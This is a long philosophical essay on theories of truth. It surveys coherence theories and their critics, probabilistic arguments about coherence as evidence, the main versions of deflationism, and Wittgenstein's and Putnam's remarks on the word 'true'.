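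Even if Davidson is right about reasons, Neurath and Hempel's conclusion does not follow, because a belief could correspond to reality without our being able to know that it does. Young fills this gap with a claim about meaning. He argues that the truth conditions of a sentence are the conditions under which speakers make a practice of asserting it, and that speakers must be able to recognise these conditions as justifying it. If speakers can recognise a sentence as justified only when it coheres with their beliefs, its truth conditions consist in coherence.

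The first step is the weak point. We learn what "It rained" means from showers we can see, and what "ten thousand years ago" means from counting years. A correspondence theorist will say that combining them gives a sentence with a definite truth condition, whether or not anyone could ever recognise that the condition holds.

### The hanged bishop

In a 1907 essay, reprinted in *Philosophical Essays* (1910), Russell observed that a set of false propositions could be perfectly coherent, as in a good novel. Such a set could include "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder", although William Stubbs, the Bishop of Oxford, died in his bed in 1901. If truth were just membership of a coherent set, this proposition would be true. Joachim had tried to rule out rival sets by appealing to experience, but Russell thought this did not help. We can picture the bishop on the gallows, and in one sense that is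 an experience of his hanging. If only the apprehension of truths counts as experience, then we are using the ordinary notion of truth to choose the set.

Bradley replied in *On Truth and Coherence* (1909) that we should ask on what principle we would accept the hanging. Considered alone, it may fit our other beliefs as well as the natural death does. But anyone who accepts it because it is imaginable must also accept whatever else is imaginable, such as Stubbs drowning at sea or dying from eating too many bananas (examples from *The Philosophers' Magazine*). These fancies cancel one another out, whereas we can't produce new perceptions at will to balance those we have. Trusting memory and testimony, unless there is special reason for doubt, gives a wider and more orderly picture of the world than trusting fancy, and in that picture the bishop was not hanged.

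Bradley's reply shows that coherence theorists need not accept every consistent story. It also gives perception a special role because we do not choose what we perceive, a reason unrelated to coherence. Bradley even said that if imagination could somehow prevail under his criterion, he would change the criterion and count as true whatever best orders the data of experience and perception. A correspondence theorist will ask where those data come from.

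Schlick pressed a similar objection against Neurath in 1934. He argued that if truth is only agreement among statements, a fairy tale free of contradictions is as true as a chemistry textbook. He wanted some observation reports to serve as a fixed standard for everything else, whereas Neurath allowed scientists to revise any report that clashed with the rest of their system. Hempel answered that the true system is the one that people, and scientists in particular, have in fact adopted, and that coherence alone does not pick it out. Young similarly answers Russell that truth is coherence with what people believe, and that nobody believes the set of propositions in which the bishop is hanged.

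In 1989 Ralph Walker raised a difficulty for this answer. If S is the set that people believe, the coherence theorist now relies on the truth of "People believe S" and has to say what that truth consists in. If it consists in a further belief, that people believe S, this starts a regress. It also gives S no advantage over the fairy tale, because we can add to the fairy tale the statement that people believe it. If "People believe S" is true simply because people do believe S, at least one truth consists in a fact and not in coherence.

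Young replies that it can be an objective fact that people believe S, while the *truth* of "People believe S" still consists in its cohering with S. He adds that the regress is harmless, since correspondence theorists have one too. If a proposition is true because it corresponds to the facts, then the proposition that it does so is true because it too corresponds to the facts, and so on. He seems right about the regress, but the rest of his reply is harder to accept. He allows that there is a fact about what people believe and a sentence that reports exactly that fact, but he has to deny that the sentence is true because of the fact.

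Russell also objected in 1912 that propositions can cohere or fail to cohere only if the law of non-contradiction holds, so the truth of that law can't itself consist in coherence. A coherence theorist can answer that the law, like any other truth, is true because it coheres with our beliefs. These include the beliefs that we reason and communicate, and that we could not do so without some such law. This answer is circular, but a philosopher who already thinks that beliefs support one another in circles can accept that.

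### Truths that no belief supports

Jane Austen presumably wrote some definite number of sentences on 17 November 1807, but nobody's beliefs support any particular number, and probably nobody's ever will. If so, a statement of the correct number is true even though nobody's beliefs support it, and truth is therefore not just coherence with someone's beliefs.

Only an omniscient being's beliefs would settle the number. Defenders of the other versions give up bivalence, the principle that every proposition is either true or false, and deny that a proposition can be true if nobody could know it. They say the objection begs the question by assuming that unknowable truths exist. In *Coherence, anti-realism and the vienna circle*, Young finds another defence in the Vienna Circle's verification theory of meaning. This theory ties a sentence's meaning to how we could verify it, which rules out truths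 that nothing could support.

The critics can argue from the example of Austen's sentences. Our beliefs support the claim that she wrote no sentences that day, or one, or two, and so on up to some very large number. On the coherence theory, this long "or" sentence is true but none of its parts is. That breaks the usual rule that an "or" sentence is true only if at least one of its parts is true, so the coherence theorist has to give up more than bivalence.

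Colin McGinn argued in 2002 that coherence theorists are committed to idealism, whether they like it or not. He combined their definition with the equivalence schema:

1. "Snow falls from the sky" is true if and only if the belief that snow falls from the sky coheres with other beliefs.
2. "Snow falls from the sky" is true if and only if snow falls from the sky.
3. So snow falls from the sky if and only if the belief that it does coheres with other beliefs.

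The weather then appears to depend on what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that McGinn reads the second line as "true *because* snow falls". Coherence theorists can reject that reading because they deny that falling snow makes the sentence true.

But the third line follows even without a "because". If the first two lines hold in every possible situation, so does the third, and no snow would fall in a world without believers. A better reply is to define the specified set as the beliefs people *actually* hold, and to use those beliefs to judge what would happen in other situations. We believe that snow would fall even if there were no people, so the theory counts that belief as true.

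Open questions still cause trouble. Suppose our beliefs support neither the claim that snow fell on some remote ridge last night nor the claim that it did not. By McGinn's reasoning, snow fell there only if the belief that it did coheres, so snow did not fall. But by the same reasoning, it is not the case that snow did not fall, which contradicts the first conclusion. Coherence theorists who leave questions open therefore seem to need a restriction on the equivalence schema that is unrelated to the liar paradox.

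### Did anyone hold the theory?

Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, argue that Russell invented the textbook coherence theory in the course of refuting it. Joachim said that the essence of truth is coherence, and he called his view the "coherence-theory". But Russell, in his objection about the bishop, treated it as the view that a proposition is true if it belongs to some coherent set. G. F. Stout wrote of "coherence" in 1908, and Bradley adopted the word in his reply to Stout, replacing his own term, "system".

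On this reading, the idealists held an *identity* theory, on which a judgement is wholly true only if it is identical with reality. Bradley thought that any judgement that differs from reality must distort it by dividing it. Even a single judgement about everything would not be wholly true unless it stopped being a judgement and became the reality it described. The idealists connected truth with coherence only because they thought that reality is coherent. The textbook theory requires many separate truthbearers related to one another, and the idealists did not believe that such things ultimately exist. Stern also separates Bradley from the textbook theory, but on the ground that Bradley was defending coherence as a test of truth.

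Candlish and Damnjanovic think that the textbook theory is unstable in any case. Most people accept that whatever is true is true because of the way the world is. A coherence theorist who rejects this looks absurd. One who accepts it, while holding that only beliefs bear on truth, is in effect treating the set of beliefs as the world, which is an identity theory again. *The Myth of the Coherence Theory of Truth* extends the historical claim to everyone usually called a coherence theorist. This is plausible for Putnam, who rejected the label, and for Davidson, who came to regret it. Young, however, has defended something very close to the textbook view in print.

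### Coherence as evidence

Davidson called a 1983 paper "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge", but he used coherence to explain why we may take our beliefs to be true, not what their truth consists in. His argument, as Brons reconstructs it, begins with how we understand other people. In the most basic cases, an interpreter has to take a speaker's belief to be about whatever causes it. If someone regularly utters a certain sentence when it starts to rain, the interpreter supposes that the sentence expresses a belief about rain. If someone appeared to be wrong about nearly everything, we would have misinterpreted them. So most of anyone's basic beliefs must be true, and if a belief coheres with most of the others, we may presume that it is true.

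Davidson summed this up in the slogan "coherence yields correspondence", but later disowned both the slogan and his paper's title. In a 1987 afterword, quoted by ZzzoneiroCosm (2019) on the Philosophy Forum, he called it "a plain blunder" to describe his view as a theory, because truth is too basic a concept to define. He also rejected the argument that correspondence must be wrong because we could never check for it, which he had come to think falsely assumes that truth must be something we can recognise.

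Probability theory gives a more exact way to ask whether coherence is evidence of truth. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.1 before anyone testifies. Each of two witnesses will assert it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. They are independent, meaning that once we fix whether the claim is true, what one witness says has no effect on what the other is likely to say. If both assert it, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, gives the new probability:

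(0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.064 / 0.1 = 0.64

One witness alone would have raised the probability of the claim only to about 0.31, so the agreement matters a good deal. But if the second witness merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.31. And if each witness asserts the claim with probability 0.5 whether or not it is true, the probability stays at 0.1, even though they agree just as perfectly. Agreement therefore strengthens evidence only when the witnesses are individually somewhat credible and somewhat independent.

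A coherence theorist might still hope that, with equally good witnesses, the more coherent of two stories is the more probable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that no measure of coherence can guarantee this, even when the two stories are equally probable at the start. An invented example shows why. Two stories each contain three claims, and a different independent witness asserts each claim. Before anyone testifies, the probabilities are:

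| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims are true | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exactly one is false | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Exactly two are false | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| All three are false | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Suppose each witness asserts a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.08. After all three testify, the probability that the whole story is true is 0.76 for A and 0.79 for B. If the witnesses are less reliable and assert false claims with probability 0.4, it is 0.30 for A and 0.28 for B. A story's coherence does not depend on who tells it, so if greater coherence always means greater probability, neither story can be more coherent than the other. Bovens and Hartmann concluded that some sets of claims cannot be ranked by coherence. Erik Olsson, who had already argued against a link between coherence and probable truth in *Why Coherence is not Truth-conducive* (2001), later proved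 a similar theorem for independent witnesses who assert the same claim.

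## Deflationism and what the word "true" is for

Correspondence and coherence theorists disagree about what truth consists in, but they agree that it consists in something. Frank Ramsey rejected that assumption in *Facts and Propositions* (1927), while analysing what it is to judge, for example, that Caesar was murdered. He claimed that to say "It is true that Caesar was murdered" is just to say that Caesar was murdered, and to call this false is just to say that he was not (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deflationism, revised June 2026). Philosophers call this the redundancy theory. If it is right, anyone who has explained what it is to judge that Caesar was murdered has nothing left to explain about the truth of that judgement.

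Gottlob Frege had made a similar observation in 1918 about "It is true that I smell the scent of violets", but he distinguished such sentences from "My conjecture is true". If we delete "is true" from that sentence, we are left with "My conjecture", which is not a sentence. "Everything Smith says is true" has the same problem. Ramsey saw the difficulty and suggested that "He is always right" means "For all p, if he asserts p, then p". He admitted that ordinary language seems to have no way of putting this without "true" or a similar word, but he thought that the word only fills a gap in the grammar and adds no content. Later deflationists built their account around this gap because it explains why we have the word.

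### From one of Smith's statements to all of them

Suppose that Jones trusts Smith completely. We can build up a statement of what Jones believes in five steps:

1. If Smith says that seven is prime, then seven is prime.
2. If Smith says that p, then p.
3. For all p, if Smith says that p, then p.
4. For all p, if Smith says that p, then the proposition that p is true.
5. Everything is such that, if Smith says it, then it is true.

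Line 1 covers only a tiny part of Jones's trust. Line 2 is only a pattern, so nobody can believe it. Line 3 is what we want to say, but it is not English. English normally generalises with pronouns such as "it", which take the place of nouns. We can begin with "If Smith says it", because "it" stands for the thing Smith says. But we can't finish with "then it", because the last "p" in line 3 marks a place for a whole sentence.

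Line 4 uses the equivalence schema to replace the last "p" with "the proposition that p is true". Each "p" is now inside a noun phrase, either "that p" or "the proposition that p", so "it" can replace both phrases. This gives line 5, which is a long way of saying that everything Smith says is true.

The schema also lets us infer a proposition from the claim that it is true. If Jones accepts line 5 and hears Smith say that seven is prime, he can infer that the proposition that seven is prime is true, and therefore that seven is prime, without knowing what truth consists in.

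W. V. Quine called the move from talking about things to talking about sentences *semantic ascent*. We can generalise from "Socrates is mortal" to "All men are mortal" by talking about men, because "Socrates" names a man, but we can't do the same with "If time flies, then time flies", because "time flies" does not name anything. Instead we talk about sentences, which we can name by quoting them, and say that every sentence of the form "If p, then p" is true. Although this generalisation mentions sentences, the word "true" lets us use it to make a point about time, snow and whatever else the sentences are about.

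Paul Horwich adds cases in which we don't know what someone said. In *Truth* (1998), the second edition of his book on minimalism, he imagines trusting Oscar's judgement about food but not quite catching his remark that eels are good. He can't reasonably conclude that eels are good, but he can believe that what Oscar said is true. This amounts to an endless series of claims, one for each thing Oscar might have said: if he said that eels are good, then eels are good; if he said that seven is prime, then seven is prime; and so on. Horwich thinks we have the word "true" solely for such purposes. He means that its usefulness explains why it has stayed in the language, and does not suppose that anyone invented it for them.

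### The main versions

Deflationists largely agree about what "true" is useful for, but they disagree about how it works. Quine did not believe in propositions, so he applied "true" to sentences. Putting quotation marks around "Snow is white" gives us a name for the sentence. Adding "is true" cancels the quotation marks and gives us back a sentence about snow. As Quine put it, "By calling the sentence true, we call snow white." So "is true" does not describe the sentence, as "is short" would. Quine limited this disquotational account to what he called eternal sentences, in which the speaker, time and place are filled in, unlike "I am hungry". The account also fits one's own language best, because removing the quotation marks from "Schnee ist weiss" leaves an English speaker with a German sentence.

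Hartry Field, who in 1972 wanted to complete Tarski's theory with an account of reference, later developed a form of disquotationalism. He thinks the two sides of a T-sentence have the same content for a given speaker, so calling a sentence true adds nothing to what the speaker already understands by it. He also extends the account to ambiguous sentences and to ones like "I am hungry". Beliefs and theories are harder to account for. If truth belongs to sentences, a true belief has to be a relation to a sentence, perhaps one in a language of thought, and a theory has to be a set of sentences. Darwin's theory in English and in German then look like two theories. A follower of Field can answer that they count as the same theory if each is a good translation of the other.

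Dorothy Grover, Joseph Camp and Nuel Belnap proposed in 1975 that phrases containing "true" work like pronouns. In "Mary left because she was tired", "she" gets its reference from "Mary". If Smith says that snow is white and Jones replies "That is true", the whole phrase gets its content from Smith's sentence, so Jones also says that snow is white. They called such phrases *prosentences*, a term Ramsey had already used. "It is true" can even replace the letter "p" in line 3: "For anything at all, if Smith says that it is true, then it is true." On this account, "it" does not refer to anything by itself here, just as "cat" does not refer to a cat in "cattle".

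This view, prosententialism, requires some strained paraphrases. "It is true that humans are causing climate change" becomes "Humans are causing climate change. That is true", which states the same thing twice. Robert Brandom avoids most of the strain by treating "is true" as a separate expression that turns any noun phrase referring to a sentence into a prosentence. "Goldbach's conjecture is true" then has the same content as the conjecture.

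Both versions imply that "is true" is not really a predicate, although we reason with it as if it were. We infer from "Everything Smith says is true" and "Smith says that snow is white" that what he says about snow is true, just as we infer from "Everything Smith owns is metal" and "Smith owns this spoon" that the spoon is metal. Prosententialists have to explain why this similarity doesn't show that "is true" is a predicate.

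Horwich takes the grammar at face value and treats "true" as a predicate that attributes a property to propositions. P. F. Strawson had suggested that we say "That's true" to agree with people rather than to describe what they said. Horwich replies that we agree *by* describing, much as we can praise an article by calling it brilliant. He also argues that a redundancy theory limited to cases like "It is true that snow is white" can't explain why "Oscar's claim is true" and "Oscar's claim is that snow is white" together imply that snow is white. If truth is a property, the inference is easy to explain. Oscar's claim has the property, so the proposition that snow is white has it, and it follows by the schema that snow is white.

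The axioms of Horwich's theory are the instances of the schema for propositions, apart from those that lead to paradox. There are infinitely many axioms, and some concern propositions that nobody can yet express, so nobody could write the whole theory down. Anil Gupta objects that a theory with an axiom for every proposition has to involve every concept.

Deflationists also disagree about how closely the schema connects its two sides. The sides might have the same meaning, necessarily have the same truth value, or just happen to have the same truth value. Tarski required only the last of these, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no deflationist has accepted a connection that weak.

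| Version | Truthbearer | Strength of the equivalence | Is truth a property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | Propositions, though not as real objects | Same meaning | No |
| Quine | Eternal sentences | Little more than a difference in notation | No |
| Grover, Camp and Belnap | None: "that is true" stands in for a sentence | Same meaning | No |
| Brandom | None: "is true" forms a prosentence | Same meaning | No |
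| Horwich | Propositions | Necessary, but not the same meaning | Yes, but not a substantive one |
| Field | Sentences, as a speaker understands them | Same content for that speaker | At most a "logical" one |

### Can one formula replace the list?

An infinite list of axioms is an awkward theory, and a single formula seems to do the same job:

- For every x, x is true if and only if, for some p, x is the proposition that p, and p.

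If x is the proposition that snow is white, we can put "snow is white" for "p". The formula then implies that this proposition is true if and only if snow is white, which is an instance of the equivalence schema, and it yields one for every other proposition too. It doesn't mention facts, coherence or anything else that might be the nature of truth. It also makes general laws of truth easier to prove than a list of instances does.

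However, "for some p", like Ramsey's "for all p", is not ordinary English. The final "p" again marks a place for a sentence, so we can't read "for some p" as "there is a thing". Logicians often take it to mean that at least one sentence, when substituted for "p", makes the rest of the formula true. Horwich objects that this reading uses the concept of truth to explain truth.

We could instead try to explain the quantifier through rules of inference, such as one that lets us infer line 1 from line 3 above. But we need such a rule for every sentence, and Horwich sees only two ways to provide them. If we say that every such step preserves truth, the explanation is circular again. If we list the rules separately, we have replaced an infinite list of axioms with an infinite list of rules. He also thinks the proposal is backwards, because we have the word "true" to save us from needing such quantifiers.

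Field avoids the word "true" by reading "for all p" as short for infinitely many sentences joined by "and", and "for some p" as short for infinitely many joined by "or". Armour-Garb and Woodbridge (2022), in *The Alethic Platitudes, Deflationism, and Adverbial Quantification*, object that even infinitely many instances joined by "and" do not amount to a general claim. Russell's case for general facts rested on a similar point.

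Their own solution comes from the logician Arthur Prior. In "I hurt him somehow", the word "somehow" holds the place of a phrase such as "by treading on his toe". It makes the sentence general, but nobody would say that it refers to an object called a "how". Prior thought that we could generalise over whole sentences in the same manner, and he made up some words to show it: "For anywhether, if Smith says that thether, then thether." Armour-Garb and Woodbridge, following another of Prior's suggestions, argue that existing English will do:

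- However Smith says things are, that's how they are.

Here "that's how they are" takes the place of the final "p" in line 3. The sentence is completely general, doesn't contain "true", and can be understood by any English speaker. If we treat the single formula in the same way, we get something much clumsier: a proposition is true if and only if things are somehow such that it is the proposition that that is how things are, and that is how things are. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge think this clumsiness explains why English has the word "true" as well. The word lets us generalise with nouns and pronouns, which are more flexible.

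One might object that "however" means "in whatever way" and so refers to ways after all. Wolfgang Künne, who defends a similar formula in *The Modest, or Quantificational, Account of Truth*, explains it in terms of ways things may be said to be. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge reject this kind of explanation because they think it would bring back a property of truth. If there are complete ways for things to be, we can treat a proposition as a set of them, and the proposition is true if the set includes the way things actually are. Künne would not mind this result, since he holds that truth is a property of propositions and does not regard his account as deflationary. Someone can therefore accept the formula without being a deflationist.

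The appeal to "however" answers the charge of circularity only if we can understand "that's how things are" without already understanding "that's true". A critic may suspect that these are the same thought in different words. Wittgenstein, who inspired Prior's proposal, equated "What he says is true" with "Things are as he says", but we could use either phrase to explain the other. The proposal also weakens many deflationists' claim that we could not express such generalisations without "true". If Armour-Garb and Woodbridge are right, "true" is convenient but not indispensable.

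### The positive thesis and the negative thesis

Deflationists claim that the equivalence schema and the uses it supports are all there is to the notion of truth. They also claim that truth has no underlying nature and no explanatory role. Each claim needs its own argument.

The argument for the positive claim is that we can derive the facts about truth from the schema, together with what we know about other subjects. One such fact is the general principle that whatever follows from a truth is true. Suppose it is true that Felix and Tom are asleep. Then, by the schema, Felix and Tom are asleep. It follows logically that Felix is asleep and so, by the schema again, it is true that Felix is asleep. We can prove each particular case this way, but critics deny that the instances of the schema allow us to prove the general principle.

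Other critics object that a list of T-sentences does not explain how truth is related to evidence, reference or meaning. Horwich answers that we also need theories of evidence, reference and meaning to explain these relations, just as we need a theory of elephants as well as a theory of electrons to conclude that electrons are smaller than elephants.

The deflationist claim that truth has no underlying nature does not follow from the account of what "true" is for. Inflationists agree that the word helps us to generalise, and a word could do that and still stand for something with a nature. Horwich argues that we have no good reason to expect truth to have one. We expect it because "is true" looks like "is magnetic" or "is diabetic", and scientists have found out what magnetism and diabetes are. But grammatical similarity can mislead us, as it does when "exists" looks like "runs" even though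 existing is hardly an activity.

He also argues that positing a nature for truth would not help to explain the schema. Suppose truth is some property F, such as coherence. We then have to explain why the proposition that snow is white is F if and only if snow is white, and do the same for endlessly many other propositions. This looks no easier than explaining the original instances.

Correspondence theorists who follow Tarski can answer that they derive infinitely many T-sentences from a few clauses about reference and satisfaction. Horwich replies that this works only for a language with a fixed vocabulary. A general theory of truth has to cover every name that anyone might introduce, so it would need a general theory of reference. That theory would have to imply that "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle, and so on for all possible names, which is another infinite list. A causal theory of reference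 might still explain what the entries on such a list have in common, so Horwich's reply is only as strong as the case against such theories.

The argument that truth explains nothing relies on paraphrase. Suppose someone says that a picnic was a failure because the forecast was true. If we know that the forecast was for rain, we can say instead that the picnic was a failure because it rained. The rain explains the failure, and "true" is useful only to someone who doesn't know what the forecast was. It is harder to paraphrase general explanations, such as the claim that people tend to get what they want because their beliefs are true.

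The case for the negative thesis is largely one of economy. We have no reason to believe that truth has a further nature unless we need one to explain something that the schema can't.

### Four dimensions of deflationism

Armour-Garb and Woodbridge divide the deflationist's commitments more finely. In *The Deflationary Approach to Truth* (2025), they describe a "broad four-dimensional deflationism" and hold that any deflationary account has to satisfy all four dimensions: linguistic, metaphysical, conceptual and paradox treatment deflationism.

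*Answering the conceptual challenge* (Armour-Garb and Woodbridge, 2023) describes *linguistic deflationism* as the view that the word "true" serves only to turn talk about sentences or propositions back into talk about the world, which is how it helps us to generalise. *Metaphysical deflationism* is the view that there is no substantive property of truth.

*Conceptual deflationism* is the view that the concept of truth is "thin". On this view, a person needs to do little more than be ready to accept instances of the schema to have the concept, and we never need the concept to explain others. Some philosophers hold that to assert something just is to present it as true, and that we cannot explain assertion without mentioning truth. If they are right, conceptual deflationism is false.

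*Paradox treatment deflationism* concerns the liar and related paradoxes. Horwich, for example, excludes the instances that cause contradictions from his axioms. He wants to exclude as few as possible and a simple rule for picking them out, but leaves the search for that rule to others. Gupta points out that if Smith utters a sentence for which the schema fails, "Everything Smith says is true" no longer commits us to that sentence, so "true" does not serve its purpose of generalising. Horwich accepts this but thinks such cases are too rare to matter much.

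Bar-On and Simmons, in *Deflationism*, also distinguish the claims about the property, the word and the concept. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge report that Bar-On and Simmons take these claims to be independent, so that one could be false and the others true, but they disagree. If there were a substantive property of truth, they argue, the word "true" would attribute it, and so would do more than help us generalise. The word would also do more than that if we needed the concept of truth to explain assertion. So a successful objection to metaphysical or conceptual deflationism would also refute linguistic deflationism, which they regard as the core of the approach. This makes deflationism easier to refute than it would be if the claims were independent. It also leaves Horwich, whom they call "a bit of an outlier" in their 2022 paper, in an unusual position, since he holds that "true" describes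 propositions but that we have the word only to generalise.

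## Wittgenstein on describing how "true" is used

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave up the search for the nature of truth in his later work, but he had earlier proposed an answer in the *Tractatus*, where he held that a proposition pictures a possible fact. The idea seems to have come to him in 1914, when he read that a Paris court had used dolls to represent a car accident. Each toy in such a model stands for a person or a vehicle, and the arrangement of the toys shows how the people and vehicles may have been arranged. The model shows a possible accident even if the real one happened differently. Wittgenstein thought that the simplest propositions work the same way, with names instead of toys. Such a proposition is true if the possible fact it pictures obtains, and false if it doesn't.

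In this account, the structure a proposition shares with what it pictures gives it meaning but does not make it true, since false propositions have the same kind of structure. For this reason, Hans-Johann Glock, in *Wittgenstein on truth*, calls the account an "obtainment theory", close to both correspondence and deflationary theories.

Paul Horwich finds three gaps in the account of truth in Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. It does not explain what makes a name stand for an object or what it is for a possible fact to obtain, and it leaves unclear how a possible fact could fail to obtain. If the possible fact that the cat is on the mat consists of the cat and the mat in a certain arrangement, it seems to exist only when the cat is on the mat. Horwich thinks that two trivial equivalences do better, without requiring a theory of picturing. The possible fact that the cat is on the mat obtains if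 and only if the cat is on the mat, and a sentence that means that the cat is on the mat is true if and only if the cat is on the mat. According to Horwich, Wittgenstein could not have accepted so minimal an account in the *Tractatus*, because he had not yet come to think of meaning as use.

### "This is how things are"

In the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein had said that every proposition has the general form "This is how things stand". In *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, he asked how people use such words (§134). He imagined someone who explains his position, says that this is how things are, and adds that he therefore needs an advance. "This is how things are" stands in for whatever the man said. The phrase has the grammar of a statement but works like the letter "p" in logic, so it would be nonsense to ask whether the phrase by itself agrees with reality. Wittgenstein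 had mistaken an ordinary phrase, used as a placeholder, for the essence of language.

If someone asks what a proposition is, we give examples, as we would for "game" (§135). In §136 Wittgenstein considers a definition that may seem better than examples, that a proposition is whatever can be true or false. Since "'p' is true = p" and "'p' is false = not-p", he argues, anyone who gives this definition is saying only that we call something a proposition when we can affirm it, deny it and combine it with others using words like "and" and "or".

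He compares the definition with the statement that the king in chess is the piece that players put in check. This is correct, but nobody learns what check is and then looks for the piece it fits. The rules for check are part of what makes a piece the king. In the same way, the use of "true" and "false" belongs to what we call a proposition. Wittgenstein allows a harmless sense in which "true" fits propositions, much as "L" fits after "K" in the alphabet (§137). We might teach a child to pick out propositions by asking whether "is true" can follow the words. This works because the child already speaks the language. So if Wittgenstein is right, we can't first settle what propositions are, without mentioning truth, and then investigate what the true ones have in common.

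The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these remarks as influenced by Frank Ramsey and quotes similar ones from manuscripts of the 1930s. In one such remark, Wittgenstein writes that "What he says is true" means the same as "He says 'p', and p is the case". He evidently knew that we often call a statement true without repeating it.

The equation also appears in *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, a selection from his notes that his literary executors published in 1956. He asks what it means for a proposition to be true, answers "'p' is true = p", and adds in brackets "That is the answer". He then suggests that we really want to know when people assert the proposition and what they do with the assertion. For "Seven is prime", the equation shifts our attention from the word "true" to how people prove and use claims about primes, which he discussed at length in his lectures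 on mathematics. In the Berfrois interview *Wittgenstein's Traction*, Horwich warns against giving such selections the same status as the *Investigations*, but the two books agree on this point.

In §241 Wittgenstein rejected the objection that his account makes truth whatever people agree to assert. He answered that people agree in the language they use, whereas what they say in it is true or false. People have to agree on how to use a tape measure before any of them can report that a table is two metres long, but their agreement does not make the table that length. Ralph Walker nevertheless attributed a coherence theory to Wittgenstein in 1989, though Candlish and Damnjanovic comment that he is "not so easily pinned down". Walker's reading has some support in *On Certainty*, the notes Wittgenstein wrote shortly before he died, which stress that beliefs form a system and doubt that "agreement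 with reality" has any clear application. But one can doubt that this phrase explains anything without holding that truth consists in coherence.

### Description instead of theory

Wittgenstein wrote in §109 that philosophers should advance no theories and should replace explanation with description in order to remove the confusions that language creates. He opened the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to students in 1933 and 1934, with questions such as "What is length?" and "What is meaning?" He said these questions give us a kind of mental cramp, because a noun makes us look for a thing it names. He suggested that we ask instead how people measure length.

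"What is truth?" also contains a noun that seems to name something. Following the same advice, we would ask what people do when they call things true. They accept a witness's testimony, concede a point before raising an objection, or tell a child which of two stories really happened. A description of these activities would tell us all we need to know to understand the word. If we still felt that it had missed the essence of truth, Wittgenstein would ask why we expected truth to have an essence.

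Horwich (2013), in *Was Wittgenstein Right?*, an essay for the *New York Times*, reconstructs the case for this method in four steps:

1. Traditional philosophers take their aims from science. They want simple general principles, deep explanations and corrections to naive opinion.
2. But they work from the armchair, by examining concepts, and concepts resist simple theories. People developed them for many different purposes, and there is no simpler, microscopic level beneath their complexity, as there often is in science.
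3. Philosophical theories therefore oversimplify, by stretching analogies and dismissing exceptions.
4. So philosophers should stop constructing theories and only expose the mistaken assumptions that make theories seem necessary.

Truth is Horwich's main example. Philosophers have defined it as correspondence with the facts, provability, practical utility and stable consensus, and he thinks every definition has turned out to be circular or open to counterexamples. Some concluded that there is no absolute truth. Others kept one of the definitions and denied an ordinary belief, such as the belief that some truths may be impossible to discover. Others decided that truth is incomprehensible, and the rest are still looking for a definition. In Horwich's view, all of them expected "true" to stand for a property with an underlying nature, as "magnetic" does. Without that assumption, the failure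 to find a definition is no longer puzzling. To understand "true", we need only grasp the trivial equivalence that makes the word useful for generalising.

The argument does not prove that there is nothing to find, since we would also expect a long record of failure if the problem were very hard. *Horwich on Wittgenstein* (Leiter Reports, 2014), a post on the essay, asks why the conclusion that philosophers should give up theories isn't a non sequitur. One reader adds that philosophers could propose new concepts that are better suited to explanation than those of ordinary language. Alfred Tarski arguably did this when he defined truth for formal languages, and logicians have found his concept very useful. Wittgenstein's advice applies best to philosophers who claim to be uncovering the nature of truth as everyone already understands it.

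Bertrand Russell complained that Wittgenstein had "grown tired of serious thinking" and had invented a doctrine to make it unnecessary. Wittgenstein admitted that he seemed to be destroying everything important, but said he was destroying only houses of cards. A blog post with the same title as Horwich's essay, *Was Wittgenstein right?* (2013), compares this to removing a blur from one's vision, which nobody would call purely negative.

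### Was Wittgenstein a deflationist?

In *Truth*, Horwich lists Wittgenstein, along with Frege, Ramsey and Quine, among the philosophers who had already expressed the rough idea behind his own minimalism. The equation in §136 supports this reading but doesn't settle it, because correspondence theorists also accept the equivalence schema, so the dispute is about what else Wittgenstein believed.

In his 1994 Dewey Lectures at Columbia University, Hilary Putnam argued that Wittgenstein was not a deflationist. Putnam had given up his earlier view, which tied truth to what people would be justified in accepting under ideal conditions, and now defended "the natural realism of the common man" (quoted in Wright 2000, *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*). Dell'Utri traces this realism to William James, John Dewey, J. L. Austin and the later Wittgenstein.

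Putnam accepted that calling a statement true asserts no more than the statement itself, but he objected to the account of meaning he thought deflationists combined with this point. If understanding "It rained on this field ten thousand years ago" consists only in knowing what evidence would entitle us to assert it, then "It is true that it rained" has no more content than that, and we lose the difference between a statement's being true and our being entitled to make it. Putnam read Wittgenstein's equation differently. The statement about rain already makes a claim about how things were, so "It is true that it rained" makes that claim too. According to Öberg's *Hilary Putnam on Meaning and Necessity* (2011), Wittgenstein's view of language eventually led Putnam to abandon the dichotomy between language and reality. If we can't describe how people use "It rained" without mentioning rain,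 we don't have to find a further link between the words and rain.

Putnam drew on Cora Diamond's essay "The Face of Necessity", which discusses what it is for two drawings of faces to have the same expression. A list of the lines and dots in a drawing would not mention the expression, even though the expression is not an extra mark on the paper. Similarly, Putnam thought that a statement's being about the rain is neither something additional to people's use of the statement nor something we can leave out when we describe that use.

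Horwich can accept most of this. Minimalism is a theory of truth, and it does not imply that understanding a statement consists in knowing the evidence for it. Putnam's objection therefore applies to minimalism only when it is combined with that theory of meaning. Putnam and Horwich disagree much more about what it takes to understand a statement than about what "true" adds to it.

Diamond, in *Wittgenstein and What Can Only Be True*, also draws attention to truths that have no intelligible negation, and discusses Elizabeth Anscombe's example, "'Someone' is not the name of someone". Anscombe thought this was obviously true but that its negation came to nothing. "The cat is on the mat" rules out a situation we can describe, such as the cat's being in the garden, whereas Anscombe's sentence rules out no such situation, though it might help a learner who has taken "someone" for a name. Nir,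 in *Truth and the Limits of Ethical Thought*, explains that Diamond finds such truths in practical as well as theoretical thought. If there are such truths, Wittgenstein's "'p' is false = not-p" does not apply to them, and his equation for "true" does not show how they differ from claims like the one about the cat.

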